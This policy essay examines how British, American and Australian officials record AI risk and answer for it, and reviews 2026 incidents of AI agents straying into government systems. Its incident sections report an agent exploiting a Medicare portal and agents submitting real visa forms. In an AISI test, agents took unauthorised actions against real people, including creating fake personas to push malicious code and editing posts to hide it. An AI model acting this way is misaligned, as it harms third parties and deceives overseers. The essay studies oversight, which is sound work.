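Britain has more paperwork on AI risk than the United States. Its best-known list of dangers is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each acute risk, meaning a sudden event such as a flood or a terrorist attack, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The lead government department, the ministry assigned to prepare for that kind of emergency, can then plan for that specific scenario. Chronic risks, which are slower, continuing problems, don't get such a scenario.

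| Document | Who keeps it | How it treats AI | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, 2025 | Cabinet Office | As a chronic risk | Yes |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | Cabinet Office | As one of several medium- and long-term challenges | Yes |
| AI Risk Register | Central AI Risk Function, set up in DSIT | In detail, including scenarios for loss of control | Apparently not |

The Central AI Risk Function is the nearest thing Britain has to an office for AI foresight. An MP asked what the government was doing to reduce the risks on the function's register. Saqib Bhatti, then a junior technology minister, replied in February 2024 that the function assesses AI risks, monitors those on the register and identifies a "risk owner" for each, meaning the person or department that has to assess and reduce that risk. He did not name any of the risks or their owners.

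In February 2026, another MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't say whether it would. He replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT's own register included loss of control. His answer shows that officials had identified and recorded the danger by then, so no later minister can claim that the government had never thought of it.

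Loss of control could be gradual, with companies and ministries coming to depend on systems they no longer understand, or it could happen in an afternoon, if an AI agent copied itself onto outside computers and began attacking them. It matters whether such scenarios are in the public register, because hospitals and local councils can't prepare for one that appears only in a register they have never seen.

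A scenario in which people lose control of an AI system doesn't need a precise probability to be useful for deciding who would switch off what. Nobody can credibly estimate that probability, and a bad estimate might be worse than none, which is an argument for leaving the scenario out. But officials could publish it while admitting that they don't know how likely it is.

The break-up of DSIT has made it harder to tell which department holds the last register, since it could reasonably belong to either of the two that now share responsibility for AI. GOV.UK lists the AI Security Institute under the Cabinet Office, but at the end of November the institute's own website still listed it under DSIT, which had ceased to exist four months earlier.

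### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page warning. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) described what might happen if AI companies increasingly delegated AI development to AI systems. Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day. LBC and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the letter's main claims, which vary considerably in certainty.

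| Claim | How sure the directors were |
|---|---|
| Companies are using AI to build their next models, and the trend is accelerating | They cited evidence for it |
| AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement ("recursive self-improvement") | "Highly uncertain" |
| On the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it | They believed it but "remain highly uncertain" |
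| Today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | "No reliable evidence" |

The third claim got the headlines, but the directors wrote only that this "could" happen and gave no date or probability. The fourth row should worry a minister more, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. If nobody has reliable evidence that a safety technique will work on the next generation of models, a company that builds them is taking a risk, whether or not AI ever learns to improve itself.

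AISI had measurements to support its concern. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was under five months. The length grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. An official who had planned around the older figure would have badly underestimated how fast AI was improving at hacking, though progress in that one skill doesn't show that AI can run a research laboratory.

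The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report. If the directors are right, a government that waits for proof will decide too late.

Burnham responded quickly. Besides setting up his Cabinet committee on AI, he called for international agreement on four principles:

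- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The Prime Minister's Office added that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed was AI-assisted.

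On the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, he had questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. His office attributed his views to conversations with AISI and the companies "over recent days". So the letter probably repeated in writing much of what AISI had already told him.

Most of these measures are requests to other people. The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long. Nothing he announced would let a minister delay a model if AISI thought its developer couldn't control it.

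### What the prime minister knew, and when

The letter appeared at 3.24 on the Monday afternoon, according to GOV.UK (AI Security Institute, 2026). That evening the government published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), addressed to the MPs who had questioned the prime minister. Both documents are public, so if a model escapes its developer's control next year, nobody will have to search his private office for a memo.

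Publication of a warning shows that a minister knew of it by that date, though he may have known earlier. British governments have been putting warnings about AI on record since 2023. That October, according to City AM's *No10*, government scientists found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though they thought one "highly unlikely". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wrote in The Irish Times (2023) that publishing the government's analysis was a "highly unusual step". He also told the public not to lose sleep over losing control of AI. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes him as saying he would not rush to regulate because it is hard to write sensible laws for "something we don’t yet fully understand".

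Because Sunak gave a reason, his successors have to consider whether it still holds. It was a fair point in 2023, but it is less persuasive now that the government has spent three years and a good deal of money on an institute set up to understand AI.

In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. That December, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan welcomed the report as proof of "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". In April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to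 do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

Shortly before Ed Davey questioned Burnham in the Commons in September, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of a threat to the human species within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times*, which described AI as "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July, and the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long".

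Ough may be too harsh. Four months is not long for a new prime minister, and Wohlstetter would point out that the earlier warnings had to compete with many others for attention. AISI's private briefings between July and November would show whether the prime minister was slow. A committee that wants to judge him fairly should ask for them, because the published letter shows only when he chose to speak.

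He chose to publish the letter. No rule required it, and publication helped him make the case for policies he had already decided to announce. A prime minister who received an equally alarming letter and wanted to do nothing could keep it private. But if publication became routine, AISI's directors might write more blandly, knowing that journalists would read their warnings. A sensible compromise would be to send each formal warning in confidence to a parliamentary committee, and to publish it after a fixed delay unless that would help an attacker.

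### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

A government can also record a warning in a risk register and still fail to prepare. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, examines how this happens. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the pandemic.

Officials had foreseen a pandemic for years, but mainly one of influenza. The 2017 National Risk Register treated other new diseases separately and suggested that an outbreak of one might kill up to 100 people. Covid killed more than 200,000 in Britain. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, concentrated on coping with the effects of a flu virus that officials assumed nobody could stop. Ministers abandoned it almost at once when Covid arrived.

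Hallett criticised the lead government department model in particular, which she thought unsuitable for any "whole-system" emergency. The health department was in charge of preparing for a pandemic, but a pandemic also closes schools, courts, borders and businesses. The health department couldn't make other ministries prepare, and nobody at the centre of government made sure they had. A serious AI attack could spread in the same way, from hospitals to payments to the water supply.

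Follow-up was poor as well. In 2016 the government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. Officials had completed only eight by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. In a smaller exercise that same year, officials considered an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but they did little about the danger afterwards.

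Hallett also found that ministers heard from too narrow a range of experts, that those experts didn't have enough freedom to disagree with one another, and that ministers didn't question them hard enough. The same could happen with AI, where British ministers depend heavily on a single institute, AISI. AISI may well be right, but somebody should have the job of arguing that it is too worried, and somebody else that it isn't worried enough.

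Among her ten recommendations, the report asked the government to:

- put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for whole-system emergencies
- plan for a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case
- hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish the findings of exercises within three months
- use "red teams", outsiders who attack the official plan
- create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and report on it, a remit that overlaps with proposals for a government chief risk officer

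She asked for a published reply within six months, and the government met that deadline in January 2025. It accepted much of the report at least in part and held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. It agreed to give the Cabinet Office a stronger role in whole-system emergencies but kept lead departments, because they have the expertise. It did not commit to the independent body, arguing that ministers should remain accountable for preparedness. But the body was meant to advise and report, not to take decisions away from ministers. It would have made ministers easier to hold to account, because Parliament would not have had to rely on them to say whether they had prepared.

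## Who can make officials answer?

Parliament can question ministers about their preparations even without the independent body that Hallett proposed. Auditors, public inquiries and journalists can find out much more. American officials also face inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. But those who see most of the evidence can punish hardly anyone, and the politicians who can end an official's career rely mostly on what officials choose to tell them.

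### Select committees in Britain

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs who examine a department or a subject. Under the standing orders of the House of Commons, it can send for people and documents, but it can't order a minister to attend. Ministers come because refusing would look bad. Civil servants speak on behalf of their ministers and, under the government's guidance, don't disclose the advice they gave. In the water utility example, the director who held up the warning for a month could appear before MPs and, within the rules, decline to tell them what he had told the minister.

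Defying a committee altogether carries little penalty. In April 2019, the Commons admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence, but by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

A committee's main strength is that it questions people in public. On 13 October 2026, the Commons business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and then from AISI and senior officials. In the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said the officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The wording is Byrne's, and the officials might have put it more favourably, but ministers will find it hard to claim later that they had a settled plan that autumn.

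The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026) five weeks after the hearing. It concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Companies currently make many of these decisions. The Society for Computers & Law reported that companies told MPs they wouldn't release unsafe models, but that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. If ministers set the thresholds, MPs could ask a minister to justify them.

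The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of unacceptable harms or thresholds of risk
2. no legal right to see models
3. no independent check on developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models
5. no required evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model
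8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
9. weak rules on liability and redress
10. weak protection for whistleblowers

Most of these gaps concern what companies must do, but closing them would also make ministers easier to hold to account. If a minister had the right to see models and the power to stop them, she could no longer use the lack of those powers as an excuse. Defined thresholds would give MPs a standard for judging her decisions.

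The business committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament. Governments have two months to reply to a committee, as with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), so a reply to the business committee is due by 18 January 2027. The committee also made a smaller request, giving ministers three months to publish their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency and name the ministers responsible. MPs can check whether they have done so a month after the reply is due.

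### The letter of 4 September

In her letter to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons science committee also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before release. A second set of questions was about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money.

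Onwurah received a full answer about Clifford by her deadline. The science minister wrote that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and had agreed precautions with the department's interim permanent secretary in August (McDonald, 2026). MPs therefore know who approved the arrangement and when. Clifford had resigned two days after Onwurah's letter, but his new job had become public only on 2 September, so it is hard to separate the effect of the letter from that of the publicity.

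On AI safety, McDonald wrote only that Narayan would reply separately, and no such reply appears to be public. Narayan (2026) did tell MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, which comes close to conceding that voluntary commitments aren't enough. But ministers choose what to put in a written statement, and Onwurah had asked particular questions.

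The two replies probably differ because Onwurah was asking about one man with two jobs, and Britain has a code of conduct on conflicts of interest. There is no similar code on how much AI risk a minister can accept.

### Replies that don't answer

A government can reply on time and still withhold what a committee wanted to know. Onwurah's committee reported on digital government in June 2026. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers declined to name the departments that lacked basic data hygiene and did not engage with the proposal for a government chief digital officer. Sometimes a chair must first find out which minister is responsible. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, had to ask in her letter *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister and department now led on that subject.

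Questioning in person works better because MPs can follow up, though the witness still decides which facts to share. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, so MPs could not tell how serious the attacks were.

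Committees also have far less expertise than the people they question. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, while MPs have a small staff, outside witnesses and briefings such as *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), which the Commons Library published the day before Byrne's hearing. The briefing is a useful introduction, but it would not equip an MP to dispute a test result.

Even so, committees can judge how well officials are preparing for a disaster before one happens. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were not doing enough about AI, and asked them to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock. Its chair, Meg Hillier, did "not feel confident" that the financial system was ready for a major incident, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.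 No such crisis had happened, so the regulators could not dismiss her criticism as hindsight.

### Congress and its subpoenas

A committee of Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but subpoenas are hard to enforce against serving officials. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The department declined to prosecute two of its own heads, Attorneys General Eric Holder and Merrick Garland, after the House held them in contempt in 2012 and 2024. Presidents of both parties have also claimed that their closest White House advisers don't have to testify. Susie Wiles, who oversees the Super Intelligence Force, could make that claim much more easily than Jay Clayton, who heads an agency that Congress created and funds.

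Withholding funding is one of Congress's stronger sanctions. Congress can also refuse to confirm a president's nominees and can impeach officials, though impeachment is very rare.

In public, Congress has directed its toughest AI questions at companies. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and demanded its records by 1 October, as reported in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after detecting rogue behaviour. Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so he could also ask the secretary of homeland security what has become of the annex on catastrophes that the 2022 law requires. Senator Ruben Gallego did question an official when he wrote to Pete Hegseth about autonomous weapons, but a senator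 writing alone can't compel a reply.

The November 2026 elections determine who controls committee subpoenas, because the majority party in each chamber chairs its committees. The president's party has held both chambers since January 2025. In any chamber that changed hands, Democratic chairs will take over on 3 January 2027 and will have much more reason than their predecessors to summon Clayton or the NSA director. They would have about six weeks to do so before the Force's term is due to end. In a chamber that the Republicans kept, Democrats will still depend mainly on letters. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so an official who received one late in 2026 could wait for it to expire.

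### Auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to see most agencies' records. Its reports contain some of the best evidence of how American officials handle AI risk.

Federal agencies had to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, including water, power and hospitals, by January 2024. In December 2024 the GAO reported that all the agencies had submitted assessments, but none had measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. Without those measurements, they could not properly match precautions to risks. The GAO found this failure of foresight before anyone was hurt and traced part of it to guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which agreed to improve the guidance.

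In a simpler check in 2023, the GAO found that 20 agencies had listed their uses of AI, but only five had given complete information about them. Its October 2026 survey of the Pentagon's AI projects was similar. In each case the GAO could only recommend changes and tell Congress if an agency ignored them.

Britain's National Audit Office has similar access to documents, but the law forbids it to question the merits of a policy. It can examine whether a department defends its computers properly. In January 2025 it reported that reviews of 58 critical government systems had found significant gaps in their defences, and that officials did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. But it must leave it to MPs to ask whether ministers should have legislated on frontier models, which is probably the most important decision about AI that a British government has to make.

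### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an American agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The president appoints the inspectors general of the larger agencies, and the Senate confirms them. They can read nearly all of their agency's records, including classified ones, and they choose most of their own subjects. The NSA's inspector general is therefore better placed than almost anyone to ask whether the director set the threshold for frontier models sensibly.

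Inspectors have so far looked mainly at agencies' own use of AI. In January 2025 the homeland security inspector general found that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but needed to do more to govern its AI systems.

Inspectors general can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they can't discipline anyone. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike from his own phone over Signal, a messaging app. Hegseth, who had declined an interview and sent a written statement instead, kept his job.

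Inspectors are also easy to remove. On 24 January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the defence, state and health departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice, with specific reasons, that the law requires. Eight sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

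The offices stayed open after the dismissals, and an acting inspector general ran the inquiry into Hegseth's messages. But acting inspectors who have watched a president remove 17 colleagues have good reason to avoid subjects that would annoy him, and there would be no record of the inquiries they chose not to open. In 2025, House Republicans also proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though Congress did not adopt the cut.

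### Public inquiries

In Britain, a minister can set up a public inquiry with legal power to demand documents and hear witnesses under oath. In 2023, the Cabinet Office lost a court case in which it tried to avoid giving the Covid-19 Inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages. An inquiry can't rule on anyone's liability, as a court can, but it can criticise officials by name.

An inquiry of that kind could probably have found the memo about the water utility, the director's request for a second opinion and whatever the private office wrote when it left the memo out. It would also have taken years. The Covid inquiry began in June 2022 and published its first findings two years later, after Johnson and his successor had both left office.

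The UK's Inquiries Act 2005 lets a minister open an inquiry into events that are merely "capable of causing" public concern, so a near miss with a frontier model would qualify. But the minister decides whether to hold the inquiry, chooses its chair and sets its terms, and few ministers will want to investigate a near miss they were responsible for. In the United States, Congress usually creates the equivalent commissions by law, which normally requires the president's signature. Neither country appears to have held such an inquiry into frontier AI.

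### Journalists and whistleblowers

Journalists can't compel ministers to answer, but they can ask every day, which makes it awkward to keep refusing. Two days after Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee, Times Radio asked Narayan about the risk of human extinction. He said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Few committees have got such a plain statement from him. A committee could now ask what he has done that matches his level of worry.

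Information laws give journalists some access to documents. In Britain anyone can request official records, and a public body normally has 20 working days to reply. In December 2024 the Guardian reported, citing an assessment released under the law, that an AI system used to detect benefit fraud had selected people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. The law is much less useful for frontier models. Officials can refuse requests involving national security, policy still under discussion or commercial secrets, and a test of an unreleased model may involve all three. ARIA is exempt from the law altogether, which made Onwurah's questions about its chair more valuable. American law has comparable exceptions and does not cover the president's closest advisers.

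A whistleblower can tell a forum which document to ask for, but is not a forum, because officials don't owe the whistleblower an explanation. American law lets intelligence officials take an urgent concern to their inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. In 2019 a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president followed this route and led to his first impeachment. In 2020 Trump dismissed the inspector general who had handled the complaint.

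British officials have less protection when secrets are involved, because the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence. The whistleblowers who spoke to Byrne's committee had worked for AI companies. No official from either government appears to have gone public about how their government handles warnings from frontier tests.

### Secret tests and voluntary promises

Most of these forums can't see the evidence that matters most. The American process for testing frontier models' hacking ability is secret, so in Congress only a few committees, mainly those on intelligence and the armed services, are likely to see the full results. Their members can't repeat what they learn, so they can't easily embarrass officials in public. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep that account secret but not to hide the date on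 which a director received a warning.

Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret material. The committee's remit covers the intelligence agencies and any other work listed in its agreement with the prime minister. It has complained for years that the list leaves out security work in ordinary departments. AISI's tests could fall outside the list too.

The British government keeps even some basic facts about AI testing secret. AISI could not test some developers' models before release, and in 2024 the science committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In January 2026, an MP asked which of four companies had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied in writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. Companies may cooperate more readily if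 the government doesn't reveal which of them gave access, but without that information MPs can't tell whether the voluntary system works.

Voluntary agreements are also hard to audit, because an auditor compares what happened with what a rule required. If no rule required a company to submit a model, or an official to ask for it, the auditor has no breach to report. Elon Musk likened the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies to "grading each other's homework", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had already complained to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that AISI's technical work was disconnected from regulatory action,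 according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Voluntary promises have some value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, counted the accord as "nonzero Actual Progress". But if a committee asks Clayton about the accord's deadlines, he will have to answer for how hard he pressed the companies, which is much harder to judge than whether he enforced a law.

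### Ranking the forums

The table ranks the forums from 1 (best) to 5 by how well they can hold officials to account for AI risk. The ranking is a rough judgment, and the order would differ somewhat between countries.

| Forum | Sees the evidence | Understands it | Can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Public inquiries | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| National auditors | 3 | 2 | 5 |
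| Legislative committees | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Press | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Public inquiries rank first for understanding because they can spend months with expert advisers. The GAO has a large science and technology staff. Some reporters know more about AI than most auditors, but they rarely see a full test report. The press ranks second for consequences because whether a minister keeps the job often depends on how long a story stays in the news.

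No forum does well on all three counts, so each depends on the others. An auditor or inspector who finds a neglected warning can tell a committee its date and which office received it, and the committee can then ask a question that is hard to evade. In the United States, this depends heavily on inspectors general, who have the best access to the evidence, but a president can remove them within hours.

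## Who answered for the AI breaches of government systems in 2026?

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, strayed into several government systems in 2026 while companies were testing them. In July, a government body was the one doing the testing, and agents run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted members of the public. In November, someone deliberately attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), apparently with the help of AI. It is harder to hold anyone accountable for a deliberate attack, because attackers usually stay hidden, whereas a committee can summon the company behind a stray agent.

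| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the authorities heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Visa applications, United States | May and August | Anthropic, date unclear | 8 October | By 10 October |
| Invented murder tip, Philadelphia | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | By 10 October |
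| AISI's own test, Britain | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI is part of the government | Early August |
| Attack on the DWP, Britain | Late November | By 26 November | The DWP was the victim | 27 November |

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research spending on medicine. The agent failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of some program files, obtained a list of others and created a small test file, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI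 agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not detect the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

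OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but took another 29 days to report it, and then sent the report to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the *Guardian*'s reporting.

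The warning then had to travel through the government:

- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** The email arrives.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** Security staff find it during a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September.** After a weekend, they start testing whether the flaw is real.
- **15 September.** They confirm it, rate the impact as low, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline.
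- **17 September.** Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services.
- **19 September.** Gallagher's team tells the offices of Marles and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Australia's AI Safety Institute hears the same day.

Nine days is much less than OpenAI took, and the staff took sensible steps in the right order. But they rated the incident by the small amount of damage it had done, so it moved up the government slowly. The incident was important because it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted, and a rating based on lost data would not reflect that.

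OpenAI made much the same mistake. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's explanation that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. When one of Gallagher's staff asked McDonald whether his agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute, he replied that it had concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. The aide suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The expectation of being questioned was useful here because it gave the aide a reason to suggest involving the experts.

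Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the usual reason for keeping a flaw quiet, that the system is not yet safe. Such an agreement would have let the government decide when the public learned that its defences had failed.

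### The hearing in Sydney

Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and criticised its use of a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. He also said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent.

On 6 October, a joint committee of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it had only partial information. A separate Senate inquiry had already invited Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to its own hearing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian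 Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites, because other people might deliberately use agents to break into them. The advice was probably right, though tactless coming from OpenAI, whose agents had just broken into an Australian site by accident.

The public learned much less about the officials that day. Most of the detail about who knew what inside the government comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Gallagher released them on 23 November, two months after Albanese's announcement, at Senator Fatima Payman's request. No official appears to have faced a public penalty.

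A national audit had already found that Services Australia processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches in the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The audit was about privacy, so it can't show that the agency should have caught an intruder who took no personal data, but it does mean that managers knew they had trouble handling breaches promptly.

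The government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence, whether the law was adequate, and whether officials had the right procedures for AI incidents. Gallagher asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected site. Ministers are considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Legislation is due in 2027. There appears to be no public finding yet on why the agency missed the agent.

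### Twenty visa applications

In the milder American case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's live website. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October, and the department confirmed that it had processed none of the forms and that nobody had hacked its systems (PJ Media, *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers*, 2026).

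In one example Anthropic gave, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form couldn't get it to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not identify the agency.

Reports differ on when 19 of the 20 visa applications were submitted. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to that August, which fits the range MeriTalk (2026) cites from *The New York Times*. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. If PJ Media is right, those 19 went unreported for more than a year.

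The Super Intelligence Force, which was less than a week old, called the conduct unauthorised and fraudulent. Anthropic replied that the practical effect had been minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could be sure of catching such behaviour. Jay Clayton, the Force's chair, then said that companies are responsible for what their products do. He also said he had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations "patch their systems", which made the company responsible for repairing those organisations' defences as well.

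The State Department does not appear to have noticed anything odd before Anthropic contacted it, but this is weak grounds for criticism, since people presumably often abandon visa forms halfway through. In Philadelphia, another Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder, and the police website's spam filter stopped it before any detective read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September but took nine days to tell the police.

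Some American cases were more serious. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had gained unauthorised access to US government websites, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Clayton's position that the developer is responsible would cover these cases too, but it doesn't settle who in each agency was supposed to keep intruders out.

### When the operator was AISI

On 28 July, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. AISI had been running a hacking challenge, 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's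 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm but conceded that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI acknowledged that it had allowed open internet access since models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agents wrongly concluded that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. AISI promised tighter controls and said that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would review the incident. Its report does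 not identify who approved the internet access.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI stopped everything within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so "quickly" is accurate only when measured from the alert. Narayan also defended Britain's voluntary testing system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

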